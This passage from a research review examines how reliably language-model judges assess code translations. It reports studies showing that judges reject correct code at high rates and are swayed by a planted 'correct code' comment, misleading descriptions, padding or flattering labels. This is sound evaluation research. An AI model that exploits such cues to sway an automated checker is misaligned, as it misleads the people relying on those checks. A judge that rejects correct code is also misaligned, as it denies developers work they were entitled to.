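| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 83% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98% | 96% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91% | 66% | 40.5% |

GPT-6.1-Sol correctly judged all 200 pairs equivalent, a much better record than any model had in the earlier studies. The collection contains no pairs that differ, so a judge that always answered "equivalent" would also score 100%. The study therefore measures false fails on whole programs but not false passes.

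It does contain a smaller test of false passes. The team gave each model single steps from its own proofs and asked whether they were true. The models agreed with the checking software on 98.8% of the steps, but most of the steps were true. Of the 411 steps that the software had refuted, the models accepted 27 (6.6%).

A model can also reach the right verdict with a faulty explanation. In one example, Opus 5.5 compared a program that draws a fractal with an optimized version of it. It correctly judged the two equivalent but stated that two variables always match at the start of each pass through the outer loop. They don't, because the programs reset them at different moments. In its formal proof, Opus handled this correctly by treating the first pass, the middle passes and the end of the loop as separate cases.

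Feedback from the checker raised the share of Opus's proofs that were valid from 54.5% to 97.5%, and the average for the five models from 56.4% to about 80%. A proof like this would be better evidence about a translation than a score, since software can check it. But the checker follows loops only for a fixed number of rounds, and using the method on COBOL and Java would require formal rules for both languages. The program pairs were also short, with a median of 42 statements in the two programs combined.

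### Graded scores and test results

Those studies ask for a yes or a no, whereas a fidelity judge gives a grade. The most direct comparison of graded scores with test results is in Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*. They introduced SWE-Judge, later renamed SE-Jury, which grades code that a model has written from a description. It sees the description, the code and a correct reference solution. The judge model is GPT-4o mini from July 2024, and it can grade in five ways:

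1. It grades the code directly, with or without the reference solution.
2. It rechecks the reasons it gave for its first grade and adjusts the grade if they were wrong.
3. It compares the code's behaviour with that of the reference solution.
4. It writes test cases and works out by reading whether the code would pass them.
5. It lists what makes the reference solution correct and looks for the same properties in the code.

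The first method has two versions, so there are six options in total and 57 possible teams of two or more. For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues tried every team on ten examples with known answers and kept the one whose average score correlated best with those answers. With so many teams and so few examples, the choice must depend partly on luck.

The table shows how closely the scores followed the test results, measured as the mean of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations. The first five columns cover HumanEval-X, a set of 164 introductory tasks in five languages, and the last covers 100 competition problems from APPS, a Python benchmark.

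| Method | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript | Go | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Judge | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| ICE-Score, which asks directly for a grade | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| One-sentence prompt | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The paper reports that SWE-Judge improved on the other methods by 175.6% to 1,691.7% on APPS. These percentages are so large because the other methods' correlations were close to zero, and SWE-Judge's 0.43 is still modest. As a rough guide, if a judge answers only yes or no, half the programs work, and the judge is equally accurate on working and broken programs, then all three correlations equal $2a - 1$, where $a$ is its accuracy. A correlation of 0.43 then corresponds to 72% accuracy, and 0.75 to about 88%.

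ICE-Score is the method in the table most like the 1-to-5 prompt, because it produces one grade on a short scale. On the competition problems, it did no better than the text-comparison formula CodeBLEU. SWE-Judge's lead suggests that checking the same code in several ways can help a small 2024 model. A translation judge could use the source program in place of the reference solution, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test translation.

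### Checking code against a written requirement

Researchers have tested model judges much more on whether a program meets a requirement written in ordinary language than on whether two programs behave the same. The tasks differ because a requirement may leave some cases open, whereas a source program does something definite with almost every input. The results are still informative, because both tasks require the judge to work out a program's behaviour from its text.

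*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes two earlier findings. On CodeJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark, models that reason before answering judged code better than models that don't. Crupi and colleagues (2025) found that model judges underestimate how often human-written Java and Python code is correct, meaning they reject some correct code.

Newer models show the same tendency in hardware design. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair contained a correct module and a buggy one, but the models saw only one module at a time. Here are six of the twelve:

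| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but Llama accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. Many of the wrong rejections occurred because the model misapplied the language's rules or invented requirements.

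The order of the verdict and the reason made a big difference to weaker models. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict first, and in 15 answers the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Putting the reason first raised the accuracy of three models by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic while the verdict still came first didn't help, but combining the two changes took GPT-4.1 from 70% to 86%. The 1-to-5 prompt also makes a model commit to a score early if it doesn't reason beforehand. But on CETBench, reasoning first reduced the share of bugs that GPT-4o found in otherwise identical programs from 81.0% to 65.5%.

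Mahmud also compared real bugs from code-writing models with artificial ones on the same 42 designs. In 504 checks of each kind, the 12 models missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one 9 times. CETBench's bugs are also artificial, so its results may overstate how well judges would do on real translations.

Farrag's November 2026 study repeats an experiment by Jin and Chen, who found that models reject many correct programs, and reject more when also asked to explain and fix the code. Farrag tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same programs and on Java versions of some of them. Farrag also corrected the benchmarks' labels, because some programs labeled correct were faulty. The table shows the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected.

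| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| 2026 models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| 2026 models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| 2026 models, labels also checked against the requirement | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows cover Python only. With the final labels, the models accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when giving only a verdict and 0.8% when giving the longer answer. The 3.7% may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

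Even at these low rates, most of a judge's rejections can be mistaken if the translator is good. Suppose one translation in a hundred is wrong. A judge with a 3.7% false-fail rate would reject three or four correct translations for every wrong one it caught.

The models differed widely in how often they rejected correct programs. When giving only a verdict, on the labels checked with stronger tests, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 10.8%, six times its rate on Mahmud's circuits, so a judge's error rate on one kind of code is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Larger models did better in the two families that Farrag compared. With the longer answer, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% and Haiku rejected 18.6%.

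The study's Java programs come closest to code translation, since they solve the same tasks as its Python programs. After the first correction of the labels, Farrag checked every program labeled correct that at least one model had rejected with the longer prompt, and found 39 more that were faulty. Of these, 28 were Java versions, many with faults such as integer overflow or negative remainders. All 39 had passed their tests, and for 29, a model that rejected the program had identified the fault. In 22 of the 39, the fault appeared only at the limit of what a number type can hold.

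## Which is right when a model's verdict and the tests disagree?

Either can be wrong. The models in Farrag's study caught faults that the tests had missed, but models also reject correct code. Someone therefore has to investigate each disagreement, and it helps to know how tests usually go wrong.

Translations are easier to test than most code. A survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the source program still runs, so it can supply the expected output for any input. Testing can still go wrong in the choice of inputs, the set-up for running the two programs or the comparison of their results.

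### Wrong translations that pass

The best recent evidence on false passes comes from *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026), which covers 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Each team reports a success rate from its own automatic check, but only one had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. Eleven teams had released runnable copies of both the C and the Rust. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs and compared everything they produced, counting a difference only where the C language defines what the original should do.

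All eleven systems had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these translations, 86 had passed the systems' own checks, including 56 that crashed or gave wrong results on ordinary inputs. For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that reveals the fault.

One of the programs calculates hexagonal numbers. The C function returns $n(2n-1)$, but the Rust translation sums a series to get $n^2$, so for $n = 3$ it returns 9 instead of 15. VERT, the system that produced the translation, had recorded a pass from a model checker, a tool that can prove a property for every input within set limits. But the released check runs the translation on 12 and a copy of the C program on 0 or 1, and it never reaches the step that compares their results. Even a working comparison limited to 0 and 1 would have missed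 this fault, because both formulas give the same results for those inputs.

A check can also run the right input and ignore part of the result. In one case, a test suite printed that a poker program had failed but exited with the success code, and the check read only that code. *MockingBird* (Ke, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of partial comparison in ten Java projects translated into Python. Of the 2,560 methods that passed when only inputs and outputs were compared, 109 failed when the comparison also included changes to objects and shared data.

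Hassnain's re-tests probably missed some defects too, since they caught only 20% to 91% of planted bugs, depending on the system. However, 54 of the 160 defects appear only on malformed or extreme inputs, which some users won't care about. For example, several Rust translations fail to parse " 12" as a number because of the leading space.

### Correct translations that fail

Rabbi and colleagues studied the opposite error. Their set contains 6,164 translations between C, C++, Java, Python and Go, and about 600 of GPT-4o's attempts failed. They inspected 150 of these failures by hand. If a translation passed after they corrected only the test set-up, they blamed the set-up for the failure. They found several causes:

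- The command for building C programs left out libraries that the code needed, such as those for very large numbers or encryption.
- Time limits came from the source language. Python usually runs more slowly than C++, so a correct Python translation could run out of time.
- Models made mistakes when converting Python tests into Java, so correct translations failed. This affected about 5–10% of the 164 programs in one benchmark. Stating the data types in the prompt cut it to below 1%.
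- Some answers mixed explanations with the code, which compilers reject, or never called the main function, so the program printed nothing.

The paper attributes only the first two to the evaluation, because the others vary from model to model. But a badly converted test also causes a false fail, whichever model converted it. A program that never calls its main function does behave differently from its source, so failing it is correct.

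The study shows that false fails occur, but it doesn't report how many of the 150 failures were false. All 150 came from GPT-4o. The three annotators read separate sets of failures, so nobody could measure how well they agreed.

Even the method of extracting code from a model's answer can change the results a lot. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models that often ignored instructions about output format. A more flexible extraction method changed measured accuracy by about 53% in relative terms, which would be the difference between 40% and 61%.

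Running two languages together brings other problems. *AlphaTrans* (2024) presents a system that translates Java projects into Python and checks the result with GraalVM, which lets Java tests call Python code. The projects' own tests covered only 57% of the methods, and GraalVM couldn't run some of those. Ke and colleagues had three people label 700 of the methods and compared GraalVM with their own technique, mocking.

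| | GraalVM | Mocking |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 301 | 507 |
| False passes | 15 | 1 |
| Failures and errors | 199 | 153 |
| False fails | 98 | 2 |
| Methods without a test | 200 | 40 |

About half of GraalVM's failures and errors were on correct translations. Many came from faults in the code that passes data between the two languages. Mocking avoids this by recording what goes into and out of each method while the Java tests run, and then giving the Python version the same data. When the Python method calls other methods, stand-ins return their recorded results, so a bug elsewhere can't make it fail. Mocking also had extra tests from an automatic test generator.

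Three mistakes in 700 may be an underestimate. The labellers' agreement, a kappa of 0.79, implies that any two disagreed on about 7% of the methods, so the labels probably contain more than three errors.

### A judge that runs its own tests

Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHFIXAGENT*, combined reading with testing. Their system, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes a source function and its translation and works in three stages:

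1. Six analyses compare the functions' control flow, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling and intended purpose. A language model does the work, but for control flow and data flow a formula accepts the pair without asking the model if the structures are similar enough.
2. A coding agent reads the six reports, then writes and runs tests in both languages. If it finds a difference, it tries to repair the translation.
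3. Another agent reviews the reports and test results and decides whether the functions are equivalent.

The main experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A verdict took about five minutes and cost $1.22 on average.

The team tried MatchFixAgent on 2,219 function pairs from 24 projects. It reached a verdict on 99.2% of them, compared with 71.6% for the existing validators, which often lacked tests or crashed. On the 1,571 pairs that both judged, they agreed 72.8% of the time. Two of the authors examined a sample of the disagreements and resolved 145, of which they decided 88, or 60.7%, in MatchFixAgent's favour. The results varied widely between the four sources of existing verdicts:

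| Existing verdicts from | Translation | Agreement | Disagreements resolved | Share in MatchFixAgent's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | Go to Rust | 63.7% | 44 | 84.1% |
| AlphaTrans | Java to Python | 69.3% | 34 | 73.5% |
| Skel | Python to JavaScript | 79.3% | 43 | 53.5% |
| RustRepoTrans | C, Java and Python to Rust | 80.2% | 24 | 12.5% |

Oxidizer did badly partly because its tests were too simple. One Go function counts characters, while its Rust translation counts bytes. The two counts match for "cafe" but not for "café", which has 4 characters and 5 bytes. The project's tests used only unaccented text, so Oxidizer accepted the translation. MatchFixAgent wrote a test with other characters and found the error. Weak tests accounted for 42 of the existing validators' 88 wrong verdicts, faults in converting data between languages for 27, and overly strict definitions of equivalence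 for 11.

MatchFixAgent did less well against the test verdicts in RustRepoTrans, a benchmark of human-written translations. Its Rust tests cover nearly every function, so the verdicts are presumably less affected by missing tests and faulty data conversion. The projects are also larger and more complex. Ibrahimzada and colleagues attribute seven of MatchFixAgent's 21 errors on this benchmark to hallucination and six to inadequate tests.

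In another six, MatchFixAgent was too strict about what counts as equivalent. For instance, it rejected one translation because the C function checks for a missing value and returns a copy of some data, while the Rust function returns a read-only reference without the check. Rust's rules already prevent the value from being missing, and a caller can't change the data through the reference, so a developer wouldn't care about the difference.

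The 12.5% also depends on what counts as a correct translation. The reviewers left out 11 RustRepoTrans disagreements because the accepted Rust version wasn't functionally equivalent to its source. MatchFixAgent was right about those under the strict definition. Including them would raise its share from 3 of 24 to 14 of 35, or 40%.

On the other three tools' pairs, seven of MatchFixAgent's 36 errors involved inputs that can't occur in normal use. For example, it found that two functions in a sentence-ranking program differ if the list of sentences is numbered from 1. The program always starts numbering at the same point, so users can never cause this difference.

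The team also checked 110 verdicts on which MatchFixAgent and the existing validator agreed, and found 106 of them correct. This lets us roughly estimate each side's accuracy on the pairs that both judged:

$$\text{MatchFixAgent: } 0.728 \times 0.964 + 0.272 \times 0.607 \approx 0.87$$

$$\text{existing validators: } 0.728 \times 0.964 + 0.272 \times 0.393 \approx 0.81$$

These figures are approximate because the samples were small and included similar numbers of cases from large and small projects. They suggest that when a model and separate tests agree, their shared verdict is probably right. When they disagree, we can do little better than chance at picking which is right unless we know more about the tests.

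Ke and colleagues report an error rate of 11.0% for MatchFixAgent on three of the Java projects, but they divide an estimated 33 errors by the 300 pairs on which MatchFixAgent and AlphaTrans agreed, instead of the 408 pairs that both judged. Dividing by 408 gives 8.1%. The true rate is probably higher than that, because the estimate leaves out any errors MatchFixAgent made on the pairs where the two agreed.

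### Do the analyses and tests help?

The MatchFixAgent paper tested a single agent that used the same model but lacked the six analyses and the test-writing stage. On 1,091 undisputed pairs, this agent reproduced 57.7% of the verdicts, averaged over the projects. The paper presents this as a 42.3-point drop in accuracy from the full system's 100%.

But the team chose these pairs because MatchFixAgent and the existing tool agreed on them, and treated the shared verdict as the right answer. The full system's 100% was therefore guaranteed, even if half of the shared verdicts were wrong.

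The single agent's result is also strangely low. Answering "equivalent" every time would have matched 862 of the 1,091 shared verdicts, or 79%. The agent did worst on the project with the most code, which suggests that it had trouble working in large projects. A second version kept the test-writing stage but left out the six analyses. It matched 60.3% of the verdicts, and the comparison has the same flaw.

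The 145 disagreements that people resolved allow a fairer comparison. MatchFixAgent was right on 88 of them (60.7%) and the single agent on 74 (51%). Those 74 were made up of 42 of the 88 cases that MatchFixAgent got right and 32 of the 57 that it got wrong. MatchFixAgent's extra components may well help, but a gap of 14 cases could be due to chance.

### What this means for a 1-to-5 score

These accuracy figures don't apply directly to the 1-to-5 prompt, because MatchFixAgent gives yes-or-no verdicts backed by running code, while the prompt produces a graded score from reading alone. The closest comparison is MatchFixAgent's input-output analysis, in which the model reads both functions and decides whether they behave the same before any tests run.

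This analysis, in which a 2025 model only read the code, accepted 321 of the 668 pairs (48%) that the full system later rejected. It rejected only 5% of the pairs that the full system accepted. The full system also makes errors, so 48% isn't an exact false-pass rate. Newer models may also read code better.

The experiment's input-output prompt, which instructs the model to give an input that would make the two programs behave differently, could also settle disagreements. Anyone can then run both programs on that input, which is much easier than deciding whether an explanation sounds convincing.

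| Judge | Tests | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejects | pass | The tests missed an input, or the judge imagined a fault or used an invalid input. | Ask for an input that reveals the fault, check that it is valid and run both programs on it. |
| accepts | fail | The test set-up is faulty, or the judge missed a bug. | Run the source on the failing input, then check the build command, time limit and expected output. |

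Even when a translation's outputs match the original's in testing, the judge may be right about a fault that appears on some other input. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) therefore recommends using evidence of equivalence from models to supplement tests, not replace them.

### Newer ways of combining models and tests

In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues went on to build a system that translates whole projects and uses a separate agent to validate the translations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the system produced translations that passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests prepared by earlier researchers. The validating agent also wrote 3,642 tests for functions that the existing tests didn't reach, and the translations passed 99.6% of these. That result is less impressive than it looks, because two people examined 502 of the new tests and found that only 71.1%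 properly exercised code that no earlier test had covered.

The paper includes examples of both kinds of test error. One prepared Python test gave a function a list instead of two separate strings, so a correct translation failed. Another test checked only that a function for splitting people's names didn't crash on "I am a Popsicle", so a translation passed even though it got the full name wrong.

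American Express gives its AI agent a narrower job. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a rule-based program translates COBOL into Java. Search algorithms then try inputs until they stop reaching new parts of the code, and the agent proposes matching changes to the COBOL and the Java to open up a blocked part. The system runs both versions on the same inputs and keeps the change only if their results match and the tests reach more code. On an internal program, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches (the possible outcomes of the program's decisions).

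The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test. But when the two differ, the agent may repair the translator and try again, so this result doesn't show how often the first translation was right. The system also runs the COBOL with simulated files and databases, so it could miss a difference that appears only with real ones.

A correct translation of a scientific program may round numbers slightly differently from the original, so someone has to decide how much difference the tests should allow. *Kaizen* (2026) tests translations from CUDA to OpenMP, two ways of writing parallel programs, by running both versions on the same generated inputs and allowing for small numerical differences. Such tests fail correct translations if the margin is too tight and miss real errors if it is too loose.

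A formal proof can cover inputs that no test would include. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) uses rules to translate COBOL into Python, then turns both programs into logical formulas. A solver searches for any input on which they differ, and the system issues a certificate if none exists. The tool supports common business COBOL, not the whole language. If the formulas describe either program incorrectly, the system could still certify a faulty translation.

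## What changes a judge's score when the translation's fidelity has not changed?

A judge's score can miss what a translation deserves in two ways. Bias is a consistent push in one direction, such as a higher score for any program with a confident comment at the top. Inconsistency is variation between runs on exactly the same input. If $f_i$ is the score that translation $i$ deserves, the score from run $r$ is

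$$s_{ir} = f_i + b_i + e_{ir},$$

where $b_i$ is the judge's bias on that translation and $e_{ir}$ is a random error that averages out to zero over many runs.

A judge's bias can be about the same for every program. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that model judges often underestimate the quality of code but still rank programs fairly well. Rankings change little when bias is uniform like this, or when a new grading range shifts every score in the same way. Bias that varies between translations is worse because it can give a wrong translation a higher score than a correct one.

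### Comments, variable names and unused code

The main evidence on code comes from Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. After removing all comments, they made six versions of each program, none of which changed its behaviour:

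- a comment at the top reading "correct code"
- a comment crediting an expert programmer
- a comment crediting a beginner
- two or three comments that describe the code wrongly
- variable names replaced by 24 random letters
- an added function that the program never calls

The judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (both mid-2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024). Each judge saw the problem and one program, explained its reasoning and then answered "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives results for two of the judges, averaged over the five languages. The first row shows the share of programs accepted before any change, and the other rows show how many percentage points each change raised or lowered that share.

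| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (share accepted) | 86.5% | 40.5% | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| "Correct code" comment | +6.3 | +11.0 | +16.2 | +16.8 |
| Expert comment | +1.3 | +2.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Beginner comment | −5.2 | −6.3 | −12.4 | −6.2 |
| Wrong description | −24.5 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −5.8 |
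| Random variable names | −0.3 | +4.5 | +5.3 | +10.0 |
| One unused function | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +2.1 |

The words "correct code" raised the share of wrong programs that Claude accepted from 21% to 37%, and the share that the 70-billion-parameter Llama accepted from 21% to 43%. A judge that looked only at behaviour would have zeros in every row after the first.

Llama's average accuracy rose from 66% to 68% with this comment. Llama had been rejecting nearly half of the correct programs, so a push towards "correct" fixed more errors than it caused. Accuracy alone would therefore make the comment look helpful.

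Across all the judges and languages, the "correct code" comment shifted verdicts by 16.2 points on average, always towards acceptance. The wrong descriptions shifted them by 15.3 points, almost always towards rejection. Moon and colleagues show one case in which the judge repeated a false description in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. In their examples with "correct code" and expert comments, the judge's reasoning about a wrong program was sound, but it still accepted the program.

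The other effects were smaller. Comments attributing the code to a beginner shifted verdicts by 5.6 points on average, nearly always towards rejection. Random variable names shifted them by 4.3 points, usually towards acceptance. Comments attributing the code to an expert had little effect on most judges, and some of the one- or two-point changes in the table could be due to chance.

Surprisingly, random names helped, even though they make code harder for people to read. When Moon and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs, names of one random letter made the judge slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this leniency increased with name length.

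They also used Gemini to test what happens when a program contains more unused code. One added function had no clear effect across the six judges, but several did:

| Unused functions added | Average length of correct programs (characters) | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

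Gemini accepted more than half of the wrong programs when they were padded with eight functions that did nothing. This is the most direct evidence here that length affects judgments of code, but the padding also makes the programs look more complex, and Moon and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effects of length and complexity.

The paper's comparison of larger and smaller models doesn't tell us much about whether size affects robustness. The paper concludes that larger models aren't more robust, citing as an example that wrong descriptions shifted GPT-4o by 20.8 points and GPT-4o mini by only 16.1. But GPT-4o mini accepted just 44% of correct programs to begin with, and the smaller Llama only 21%, so these judges had less room to become stricter.

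To reduce the biases, Moon and colleagues had Gemini write at least three test cases for each Python problem and work through them by reading the code, without running it. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on wrong ones. This helped most against the wrong descriptions, whose effect on correct programs shrank from 10.8 points to 3.3. But the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before.

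The test cases also made the judge worse on unchanged programs. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8% because it accepted only 63.8% of the correct ones. Working through tests by reasoning alone is error-prone, and running them would avoid that problem.

*The effort halo*, an undated blog post from the software vendor Faros AI, describes a different pattern. Its judges favoured some coding styles over others, but adding comments, persuasive language, logging or error handling didn't raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Comments may inflate newer judges' scores less, but a vendor's blog post is weak evidence for that.

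### Labels attached to the code

A judge's prompt often includes more than code, such as a label that may identify the model that wrote the program or mark it as a second attempt. *Bias in the Loop*, from April 2026, measured how such labels change verdicts when the code stays the same.

The audit used 5,352 pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, each with one good answer and one bad one, covering code generation, code repair and test writing. The judge had to pick the better answer, and the prompt included a short note about each. One prompt, for example, described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as an unrefined draft. The flattering note always went to the first answer, whether or not it was the good one.

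In the audit, the two open models judged every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer about half the time. The table shows how often each judge picked the first answer on code generation, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (2024) | Qwen3-4B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 58% | 46% |
| Has a confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
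| Is a refined revision | 85% | 56% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 52% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 59% | 47% |
| Is in a style that 90% of developers preferred | 56% | 43% |
| Is long and highly detailed | 29% | 39% |

The notes changed which answer the judges picked but hardly changed how often they were right. Averaged over both orders, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy stayed between 50% and 55% under every note, and Qwen3's stayed between 69% and 73%. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy was close to chance even without a note, which may be why a short note about tone could determine nearly all of its verdicts. Qwen3 was right more often, and the same note shifted its choices by only nine points.

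Qwen3 gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, because it often started solving the programming task itself or kept writing until it ran out of space. Its figures cover only the cases in which it gave one.

The audit also tested a GPT model of unspecified version, but only with the good answer first. On code repair, a note calling that answer a refined revision raised accuracy from 82.9% to 92.5%. Because the note pointed to the right answer, this gain doesn't show better judging. The same note on the bad answer would probably have lowered accuracy, as it did for both Qwen models. When the GPT model judged tests, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.7% if the note described the good answer as long and detailed.

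Labels affected judgments of hard pairs the most. The "refined" note raised the GPT model's accuracy on hard repair pairs from 65.8% to 84.4%, while its accuracy on easy pairs stayed at about 97%. A judge seems to rely on labels mainly when it can't decide from the code.

A label can also shift a judge's probabilities without changing its verdict. In the audit, for one easy pair with the good answer second, praising the tone of the bad answer cut Qwen2.5-Coder's probability for the right verdict from 0.98 to 0.59, but the verdict stayed the same.

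The "long and detailed" note made judges less likely to pick an answer, which seems to contradict the results on unused code. But the note only claimed that the answer was long, while Moon and colleagues made the programs longer, so judges may dislike the description "long" and still be swayed by length itself.

The audit also measured order effects. Without any notes, Qwen2.5-Coder was right on 61% of code-generation pairs when the good answer came first and 44% when it came second. Qwen3 did better when the good answer came second, at 75% compared with 68%. These results are clearer than the swap figures in Wang and colleagues' translation study, which contradict the accuracies reported beside them. Order effects of this kind arise only in pairwise comparison, because a judge scoring individually sees only one translation.

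The evidence on self-preference in code is weaker. Telling a judge that its own model family wrote the first answer made almost no difference on code generation, and the GPT model's accuracy stayed at about 80%. But the audit tested only the effect of this label, so a judge might still favour code that looks like its own when it isn't told who wrote it.

### Which of these effects could reach a translation score?

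Neither study tested translation, so this part is inference. The effects might differ in translation for at least two reasons. A translation judge can compare the code with its source, whereas the judges in Moon and colleagues' study had only a description of the problem. Those judges also answered yes or no, and a bias too small to change a yes to a no could still change a 1-to-5 score.

Comments are probably the greatest risk, because translations contain so many of them. Some come from the model that wrote the translation. Suppose it adds one to the dial function from earlier:

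```
/* Wraps around for negative n, exactly as in Python. */
int position(int n) { return n % 10; }
```

The comment is false, since for an input of −7, C returns −7 and Python returns 3. It claims that the code is correct and also misdescribes it, combining the two features that had the strongest effects in Moon and colleagues' results. A judge that accepted the comment would have no reason to check what `%` does with negative numbers.

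Other comments come from the source. A COBOL comment from 1994 might describe interest as rounded to the nearest cent, although a programmer later changed the code to drop fractions of a cent. A good translation drops them too and may carry over the old comment. The judge might then give a correct translation a low score because the code doesn't match its comment. The source contains the same mismatch, so a careful judge could notice that the translator didn't introduce it.

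Renamed variables probably matter less, because translators usually make mild changes, such as turning `total_sum` into `totalSum` to suit Java's conventions, whereas the experiment used 24 random letters. If a score covers only behaviour, any effect of names is a bias. But the 1-to-5 prompt also covers style, so a slightly lower score for new names may be consistent with the rubric.

Code length could skew comparisons of scores across languages. In Moon and colleagues' collection, the Python programs averaged 346 characters and the Java programs 1,652. If judges are more lenient with longer code, translations into Java might score higher than equally good translations into Python. Wordy translations with leftover helper functions might also score higher. However, the experiment lengthened programs within one language, and a judge may well expect Java to be longer, so the effect may not carry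 over to comparisons between languages.

Labels matter mostly in automated systems. Many translators repair their own output, and a judge could score the new version higher just because the prompt calls it "revised" or "fixed". The judge in SwiftTrans, which decides whether a list of edits would improve a translation, might be similarly biased towards making the edits, although its training may have removed this bias.

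All of these effects should be strongest where the judge is least sure. With a strong translator, that means the translations with subtle bugs.

### The same input, a different score

Language models usually pick each word at random, with more probable words picked more often, so a judge can give two different scores to the same translation. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word.

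Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how much each judge's scores vary by running it three times with the same prompt and settings. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B (2024), a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and Qwen3 32B (2025). The table gives the agreement among each judge's three runs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Is a summary consistent with its article? | Which of two chatbot conversations is better? |
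|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen version | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

The right-hand column is for MT-Bench, where the judge can also declare a tie. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a scale on which 0.265 is fair agreement and the other two figures are moderate. Haldar and Hockenmaier aim for 0.8, which none of the judges reached on either task.

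Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases. In each of the other 38.7% of cases, at most one of the three pairs of runs can match, so two runs agree on average on at most 61.3 + 38.7/3, or about 74%, of cases. Rerunning Qwen3 would therefore change at least about a quarter of its verdicts.

Consistency also depended on which quality the judges were scoring. On a set of news summaries graded from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about fluency. A score for how natural translated code reads might vary more than a score for its behaviour, though nobody has tested this.

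None of these were code tasks, apart from a few MT-Bench questions. *Bias in the Loop* measured consistency on code by running each judge twice on the same pairs at a temperature of 0.6. With two possible answers, a judge choosing at random would give the same answer both times in half the cases.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT model, version not named | 85.1% | 92.6% | 69.9% |
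| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
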